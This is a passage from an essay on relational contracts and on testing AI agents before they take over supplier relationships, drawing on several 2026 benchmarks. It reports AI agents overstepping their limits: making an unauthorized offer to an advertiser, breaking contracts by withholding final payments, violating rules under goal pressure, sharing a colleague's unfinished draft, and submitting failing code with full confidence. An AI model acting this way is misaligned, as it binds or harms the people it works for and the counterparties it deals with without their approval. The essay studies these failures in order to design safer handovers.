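2. Agree on a shared vision. At a three-day workshop, the team chose four aims, including excellent care and a service that was good value.
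3. Adopt six guiding principles: reciprocity, autonomy, honesty, loyalty, equity and integrity. The contract explained each one. Loyalty, for example, meant "We will value each other's interests as we value our own."
4. Settle the responsibilities, prices and measures of success, and make sure that they fit the principles.
5. Set up ways to keep talking. Four joint teams meet regularly, and on each team an administrator and a doctor are paired so that either can phone the other when something can't wait.

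They signed the contract in July 2018. It didn't mention pandemics. In 2020 the number of patients fell by 60% as the hospitals cleared beds for Covid, although those who remained were sicker. The doctors worked out a new schedule that cut their paid hours but kept everyone employed. Both sides report a much better relationship.

Another case involved the accounting firm PwC and ISS, which managed PwC's Dutch offices. Under their old contract, PwC cut costs by holding fewer meetings, which it was entitled to do, but gave ISS very little notice. ISS lost a profitable line of work just after agreeing to share the cost of extra hosts. After the firms signed a formal relational contract, a security subcontractor needed to raise its price by more than the 2% its contract allowed. PwC agreed to absorb the increase, and one interviewee doubted it would have done so under the old contract.

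These success stories come from people who chose the method, usually after a crisis, and Frydlinger helped develop it. Frydlinger and Hart concede that the sample is small and that they can't separate the effect of the principles from that of the rest of the process. They also cite reviews of experiments in which communication raised cooperation and talking face to face worked better than writing. The hospital staff may have gained more from meeting in person for three days than from the document they produced.

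### What principles might save

Frydlinger and Hart base their economic argument on the idea that people who feel cheated often retaliate in ways no contract can prevent. They call this shading. A carton supplier might shade by taking longer over rush orders.

Suppose energy prices jump and the supplier needs longer production runs. If the food maker ordered in bulk, it would spend £10,000 on storage and the supplier would save £16,000, so the two firms together would gain £6,000. In standard theory, the supplier pays the food maker, say, £13,000 to do it. Frydlinger and Hart think the supplier may refuse to pay for a concession she believes a decent customer would make anyway.

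Let g be the share of the concession that the food maker grants, and e the share that the supplier thinks she is owed. Let θ be the harm she does to the food maker for each pound of her disappointment. The total waste is then

(1 − g) × £6,000 + θ × (e − g) × £16,000.

If each side thinks only of itself, the food maker grants nothing and the supplier expects everything, so g = 0 and e = 1. With θ = 0.25, the waste is £6,000 + £4,000 = £10,000. A promise to weigh each other's interests might lead the food maker to grant 40% and the supplier to expect 60%. They would still disagree, but by less, and the waste would fall to £3,600 + £800 = £4,400.

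The model assumes that written principles make each side care more about the other, which is what a skeptic would doubt. It also leaves out the time needed to agree on those principles. A three-day workshop for 24 people takes 72 working days, far too many for a carton account worth £26,000 a year. Frydlinger and Hart accept that a conventional contract is enough for simple transactions.

### Principles are open to dispute too

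A firm that has promised "equity" may still disagree with its partner about what is equitable. The best test is an experiment in *Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021). Pairs of buyers and sellers chatted for 15 minutes and made a nonbinding agreement, knowing that the game would change after five rounds but not how. At first the best product was worth 100 points to the buyer and cost the seller 40, so a price of 70 gave each a gain of 30. After the change it was worth 200, so the old price would have given the buyer 130 and the seller 30. The buyer could also sometimes get a good deal elsewhere.

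Only 30% of the pairs had agreed on a general principle. Those pairs went on to earn 1,752 points on average, while pairs that had agreed only on a fixed price and quality earned 1,348. But the pairs that thought of principles may already have been better at cooperating. When the researchers prompted another group to think about principles, many more pairs wrote one down, and more of them settled on the best quality straight after the change. But some buyers then paid less than their sellers expected, and the resulting quarrels wiped out any long-run gain. A principle therefore seems much less useful to people who adopt it because someone prompted them to.

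Vague wording also creates a legal risk. Frydlinger and Hart admit that an opportunistic party could threaten to sue over an ambiguous principle to extract a concession. They would still put the principles in the contract, partly because the people who negotiated a deal eventually leave. A replacement, the "new sheriff in town," may wonder whether informal promises apply to him, and an AI agent that takes over an account is an extreme case of such a replacement.

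In a 2016 study, Gillian Hadfield and Iva Bozovic interviewed companies that relied on innovation and wrote careful contracts they rarely expected to enforce in court. Hadfield and Bozovic describe these contracts as "scaffolding" for informal relationships. The contract gives both sides a common way to decide whether someone has broken their word. If someone has, the other side responds as Macaulay's businesspeople did, by complaining, withholding favors or taking its business elsewhere. The carton firms might need only a clause naming who will talk to whom before either side changes an old practice.

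### Whether cheap drafting will make contracts complete

If AI can draft a clause in seconds, firms might write down everything. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) mentions economists' speculation about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents make bargaining so cheap that firms can tailor every deal. The name comes from Ronald Coase, who studied the costs of using markets.

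Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, applies a theory by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry that separates the cost of writing distinctions into a contract from the cost of proving afterward what happened. A contract with ten grades of performance needs rules to tell each grade from the others. The number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of grades, but each new grade improves fewer decisions. Proof costs less because the parties have to prove only what happened. Rinehart infers that AI should make contracts more complete by making drafting cheaper, though he doubts this will happen soon. He expects rules against unlicensed legal practice to get in the way, and he doubts that an agent's logs would satisfy a court.

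The theory also gives reason for doubt, because Corrao and colleagues find that even tiny drafting costs are enough to keep contracts incomplete. Cheap drafting will therefore make contracts more detailed but not complete. Somebody still has to read the clauses and agree to them. An AI could draft 500 winter scenarios for the carton contract in a morning, but the supplier would then need a lawyer to check them.

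Fast drafting also doesn't help with a situation that neither side imagines, or with a fact that neither can prove, such as whether the supplier was short of cash. Some of the work that AI would save may be useful. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that the slow exchange of promises and counter-promises is part of what builds trust. If two agents settle everything overnight, the people they work for may never learn what worries the other side.

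Recent models leave out contingency clauses, such as a lower payment after a short delivery, even though AI should make these clauses easy to draft. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts over up to 50 rounds. In some versions, prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied at random. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts included a contingency clause. About 15% of the time, a model accepted a deal that left it worse off than no deal. The models added contingencies when told to, but this hardly made the contracts more complete or easier to keep.

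The models then had to carry out 180 ready-made contracts. Against partners programmed to cooperate until someone cheated them, they broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often when it played the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods arrived. Easier contracts made little difference. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

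The original prompt told the models only to maximize their payoff, and they couldn't renegotiate, so a business agent with better instructions should behave better. But a firm shouldn't assume that its agent will keep a commitment just because it's in writing.

### An entry for the carton supplier

A firm can get most of the benefit from a short internal register. Here is an entry for the invented carton case, written after the retired buyer confirmed the arrangement and the controller decided to keep it.

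| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who is owed | The carton supplier, as a company |
| What it expects | Payment by 10 January every winter, and fair warning of any change |
| Purpose | Helps the supplier through the months when it is short of cash |
| What it does in return | Waives rush charges, on about six orders a year so far. Nobody agreed on a number |
| Evidence | Eight winters of early payment, 48 rush orders without a charge, the retired buyer's account by phone, the agent's message to the supplier in June |
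| Confidence | 95% that the buyer made the commitment. Unknown whether it covers a winter when the supplier has plenty of cash |
| Who may release it | Anyone the supplier allows to settle payment terms. The controller can decide to end it after fair warning, but can't release the food maker from it |
| Next review | October, or as soon as the supplier changes owner or sends a rush charge |
| Who may read it | The controller, the purchasing manager and the payments agent. Nobody who negotiates carton prices |

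The 95% follows from the earlier figures. The payment records alone made the arrangement 50% likely, and the buyer would confirm a real arrangement 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, so his "yes" raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025). Without that call, the entry should read "suspected, 50%" so that a later agent doesn't mistake a guess for a promise. This January's payment needs no estimate because the agent promised it in June.

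The line stating the purpose helps the agent decide what to do if the 10th turns out to be the wrong day, but it could also do the supplier more harm than any other line. If one agent both pays invoices and negotiates prices, the firm should remove that line and tell the agent to ask the purchasing manager before changing anything.

The supplier doesn't need to see the register, but she should know the part that concerns her. The controller could let the agent write to her, "We plan to keep paying by 10 January each winter. If that has to change, we'll tell you by October." This puts only the food maker's promise in writing and leaves her free to be generous about rush orders. It also gives her a chance to say if she understood the arrangement differently.

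### What to leave with a named person

Some things don't belong in any register. If the supplier's owner tells the purchasing manager that she is ill and may need some patience this spring, he should keep the details to himself. Small favors that neither side is counting are also better left out, because listing them would make them look like debts. But if someone wants to hide an understanding from an auditor or a court, that is a reason to report it.

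The agent still needs to know there is something to ask about. For the owner's illness, the register can say, "Before pressing this supplier about a late delivery, speak to the purchasing manager." That reveals very little, but it stops the agent from enforcing the contract in ignorance. It works only while the manager is there to answer, so the entry should also name a second person. The manager should brief that person, with the owner's permission, before leaving.

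The promise about the press belongs in the register, because forgetting it could cost the owner a great deal. The entry can record that she has relied on the promise without mentioning that she let her insurance lapse.

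## Testing an agent before it takes over a relationship

A register covers only the commitments somebody has already found. Before the food maker in the carton example hands its supplier accounts to an agent, it needs some idea of how the agent will treat commitments missing from the register. Several published tests measure related skills, but none measures quite that.

### What published tests measure

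Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 scenarios in which the user of a simulated iPhone asks for something simple and leaves out a requirement that most people would take for granted. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent passes if it meets four conditions:

- It pairs and connects the colleague's AirPods.
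- It turns on mono audio, because otherwise each person hears only one side of a stereo recording.
- It centers the left-right balance, which is set far to the right.
- The podcast is playing at the end. Turning on mono audio pauses it, so the agent has to restart it.

In one scenario from Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), the user never mentions the sound settings, but the agent can find them by looking. The agent fails the whole scenario if it misses any of the four conditions. By this measure, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, although it met 72.7% of the conditions in an average scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the March 2026 leaderboard with 53.2%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, got 45.9%, but the margins of error overlap. The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

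The leaderboard includes none of today's leading models. Some newer models appear in *EnigmaForge* (2026), where a model has to identify an unstated problem, get every fact right and take the required action. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.1 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 22.0, even though it was second best at working out the facts. A model can evidently work out what happened and still fail to recognize what it should do.

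Programmers often have to work out what a user's request leaves unsaid. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) took 163 requests that developers had already dealt with and used the developers' changes and discussions to list what each request had left out. The average was 4.53 points per request. In one request, a user complained that a data program stripped the spaces around values in tab-separated files even when the option to strip them was off. The user didn't say that the program should keep handling comma-separated files as before, but a fix that changed both would have been wrong.

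Three coding agents, each paired with six models, resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Depending on the pairing, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed mainly because the agent missed a requirement, and for most pairings this was the biggest cause of failure. *PRAXIS* (2026) adds that coding agents don't recognize when they lack a project's tacit knowledge. They therefore have no reason to ask anyone for it. One agent submitted tidy code with full confidence, and the code failed every test.

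*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an unwritten commitment. At its fictional company, one customer's contract sets the service credit at zero. But on a recorded call, a salesperson promises that customer five percentage points off for each month with an urgent support ticket, up to 15, and admits that this is "not in the contract paperwork yet". An agent has to find the remark among 23 calls and then count the tickets. Agents got this right in 10 of 36 runs. Across eight questions about hidden facts, the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of 24 runs.

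Two of the eight questions required agents to choose between similar records when nothing identified the right one, for example to determine which of three renewal offers a customer had signed. Together, the agents answered these questions correctly in one of 72 runs. The four strongest agents made fewer searches on these two questions than on any others and never declined to answer. On the carton account, an agent that behaved this way would read "30 days" in the contract and stop searching.

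*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a whole job. An agent spends one simulated day working at a small organization, where other language models play its colleagues, and it may inherit open requests and existing commitments. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, completed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three tries but only 50.0% all three times. In one task, it managed a television schedule after a network broadcast had displaced an advertiser's show. In two of three runs, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved one.

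On a supplier account, an offer like that could bind the firm. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were only technically difficult, but only 61.3% of the organizational checks on discretion and fairness. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

### Why fair tests leave out the hard cases

To be fair, these tests hold an agent only to expectations it could have inferred or discovered, which limits what they can test. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's reviewers removed requirements that reflected one author's idiosyncrasies. In *CoworkerBench*, every check must cite somewhere the agent could have learned what was expected. The salesperson's promise in *Era by Eon* is missing from the contract, but she made it on a recorded call. *NormGym*, the simulated community where Li and colleagues hid arbitrary rules, marks each violation with a red X.

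The carton arrangement would fail most of these fairness checks. It is arbitrary and applies to one supplier, and the two people who knew about it never mentioned it on a recorded line. A reviewer would probably remove it as a trick. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) surveyed 522 prominent benchmarks and found tacit knowledge in only two and knowledge held by colleagues in only four.

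A test can include such cases fairly by letting the agent ask questions. The agent can't be expected to know what two people agreed in private, but it should find out before it ends an eight-year practice. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's agents could not ask the user questions, and neither could those in *SWE-RPG*.

### A test with commitments and habits mixed together

A firm can build a more suitable test from its own past.

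1. Choose relationships that someone who ran them can still describe. Interview both sides separately, and count a practice as a commitment only if both accounts agree that somebody relied on it.
2. Copy the files as they stood before the handover, and remove every email, note and transcript that states the understanding. Remove a similar number of harmless messages from the other files, or the gaps will give the answer away.
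3. For each commitment, add a habit that looks the same, such as another supplier that the firm paid early for no particular reason.
4. Give the agent an instruction that would end the practice, along with the savings target it will have in the real job.
5. Let it question the former buyer, the manager and the supplier. Each should know only what that person knew at the time, and some shouldn't reply.
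6. Write down the correct outcome of each case before the agent starts.

The pairing in step 3 catches agents that have one fixed policy. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) applies the same idea to group chats, where one group expects a written reply and another only an emoji. A model that always writes a polite reply will pass in the first group and fail in the second. In its test, six models followed an unstated norm of informal address 99.3% of the time, but one of formal address only 64.3% of the time.

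The savings target in step 4 matters because an agent can find a rule and still break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents goals that they could reach only by breaking a rule. Equipping the agents to persist until they finished raised violations of rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%, compared with 8.5% when the user stated the same rule. When agents broke a document's rule, they had nearly always seen it already.

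Hsu and Lu's *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) offers a useful design for step 5. It splits the knowledge needed for 18 tasks among six simulated parties, who answer only within their own remit and never refer the agent to anyone else. Real people would be better than simulated ones because they leave out more.

Step 6 keeps the grader from missing the same problems the agent misses. When Barres, Mekala and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the checks, four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. All of them approved of the days when the agent made the advertiser an unauthorized offer.

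The test still covers only commitments that people remember and are willing to discuss. It will miss an understanding that both sides have forgotten or that one side has a reason to hide.

### Scoring 40 commitments and 40 habits

The agent can keep a commitment, ask about it, or silently break it. With a habit, it can wrongly treat it as binding, ask about it, or correctly drop it. The table gives invented results for four agents. The last column uses the earlier carton figures of £26,000 for breaking a commitment, £4,000 for needlessly continuing a habit and £200 for a question, assuming that every question gets a correct answer.

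| Agent | Commitments kept | Commitments asked about | Commitments silently broken | Habits dropped | Habits asked about | Habits wrongly treated as binding | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | £16,000 |
| Never asks, obeys every instruction | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | £1,040,000 |
| Never asks, changes nothing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | £160,000 |
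| Asks selectively | 18 | 20 | 2 | 30 | 8 | 2 | £65,600 |

Each of the first three agents looks perfect on some measure, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that result. The agent that always asks never breaks a commitment silently. The one that obeys every instruction drops all 40 habits without taking up anyone's time, and the one that changes nothing keeps all 40 commitments.

The selective agent can tell some cases apart only because the files still contain traces, such as the rush charges that the supplier never billed. If a commitment and a habit are supposed to have identical files and an agent sorts them correctly without asking, it either got lucky or found a trace, such as an email, that was left in by mistake.

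Always asking is cheapest here, but the equal mix of commitments and other practices makes it look better than it would where commitments are rare. In the earlier case, 5% of 1,000 practices are commitments, and a tired manager dismisses a third of the real ones that the agent asks about. Always asking then costs about £633,000 and selective asking about £515,000. A firm should therefore adjust the results to its own mix before choosing an agent.

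Testing an agent on 40 commitments also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The selective agent broke two of them, or 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 17%. If another agent broke six, its range would be 7% to 29%, and the firm couldn't be confident that the second agent was worse. Even a perfect result could be luck, because an agent that breaks 7% of commitments has about a one in 18 chance of breaking none of the 40. If the test had 160 commitments and the selective agent still broke 5%, its range would narrow to 3% to 10%.

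Few firms have 160 known commitments to test. We supposed that the food maker had 30 such arrangements among its 300 suppliers, so it would have to include customers and employees just to reach 40. Running each case several times is worthwhile because Astra 6.2 often passed a task once and failed it the next time, but running the same 40 cases three times doesn't show how the agent would handle any other commitment.

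The firm should also repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default, but prompts that left requirements unstated were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

### Handing over in stages

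Tests on old files can't show how the supplier will react to the agent, so the firm should hand over the relationship gradually. The food maker, for example, could have started the handover a year before its carton buyer retired.

At first the agent would only predict what he would do. When the January invoice arrived, it might write "pay on day 30", and he would pay on day nine. Someone would then ask him why, while he still worked there. This gets around the problem that *PRAXIS* describes, because the mismatch reveals the gap in the agent's knowledge even if the agent doesn't notice it.

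But an agent with eight years of payment dates will probably predict correctly that the buyer will pay on day nine, without knowing whether paying then is a habit or a commitment. So it should also predict what would happen if the buyer paid on day 30. The buyer can correct that answer even though he has never paid that late.

In the next stage, the agent drafts messages and payments, and the buyer approves or changes them. His changes are most useful if he briefly explains them. If he stops changing the drafts, either the agent has learned the job or he has stopped reading them. The food maker could find out which by occasionally inserting a draft with a deliberate mistake.

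After that, the agent could act alone on matters that the firm can reverse, such as a routine order it can cancel the same day. Some actions have effects that a later correction can't undo. In the television task, the agent tried to withdraw one of its unauthorized offers, but the advertiser had already received it. Similarly, if the agent pays the carton supplier late, she will already have had to manage without the money. The agent should need approval for any promise, any refusal and any change to an old practice until it has a good record on other matters.

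The food maker should also leave some accounts with people for comparison. Suppose it moves 150 of its 300 suppliers, chosen at random, to the agent. If 15 of those 150 start charging for something they used to do for free, compared with five of the other 150, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Warning signs once the agent is working

Suppliers seldom announce that they feel badly treated. The firm has to watch for small changes, most of which can also have harmless causes.

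| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier asks for a person, or rings the retired buyer | The agent's messages are confusing | What she wanted to discuss |
| Favors dry up, such as free rush orders or early word of a shortage | The supplier is unusually busy | Whether suppliers that people still handle have changed too |
| Promptness turns exact: a customer who used to pay in 20 days now pays on day 30 | The customer has new payment software | Whether the change followed something the agent did |
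| Messages start to quote the contract | The supplier has a new finance director | Whether the tone changed after a late payment or a refusal |
| Colleagues work around the agent | It sends too many alerts | What they no longer want it to see |

The third sign is that a supplier's performance drops to exactly what the contract requires, which is easy to mistake for good news. For example, a carton delivery that used to come a day early and now comes on the deadline still counts as on time in the food maker's reports. The supplier may have decided to do no more than the contract requires because the food maker now does the same for her.

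Someone who knows the supplier should read a sample of the messages every month, because the agent may miss signs that she is unhappy. In *SCENE*, models backed down after 80.4% of direct complaints but only 61.4% of mocking ones. If the supplier writes, "How lovely to hear from the computer again," an agent might log her as satisfied.

Colleagues can be offended as well. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), a study of AI agents on workplace teams, describes one that tagged a vice president in 16 software bugs. The agent also sent a team the link to an unfinished poster before its creator was ready to show it to anyone. The agent had access because the file was in a shared folder, but the creator hadn't meant that as permission to pass it around. People who experience this may start keeping drafts, and perhaps news about suppliers, where the agent can't find them.

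### Why harm may show only after months

*CoworkerBench* covers a single day, and a typical trial in a firm might last three months. Neither is long enough to test an agent on the carton account. The food maker places about six rush orders a year. If they come at random, and the supplier forgives one more rush charge after the first late payment before she starts to bill, there is a 56% chance that a three-month trial will end before she bills for a rush order. The firm would then see the saving and no loss. Over a full year, that chance falls below 2%.

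Other losses take longer to appear. A supplier who depends on the food maker for much of her income can't risk reacting until she has found another customer. She may say nothing until the contract is up for renewal and then quote a higher price, which the food maker could easily attribute to the cost of paper. She may also assume that the first late payment was a mistake by someone new, and decide otherwise only when it happens again the following January.

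The trial should therefore last through at least two winters and one contract renewal, while people still handle some of the accounts. Even then, it may not test the old buyer's promise about her press.
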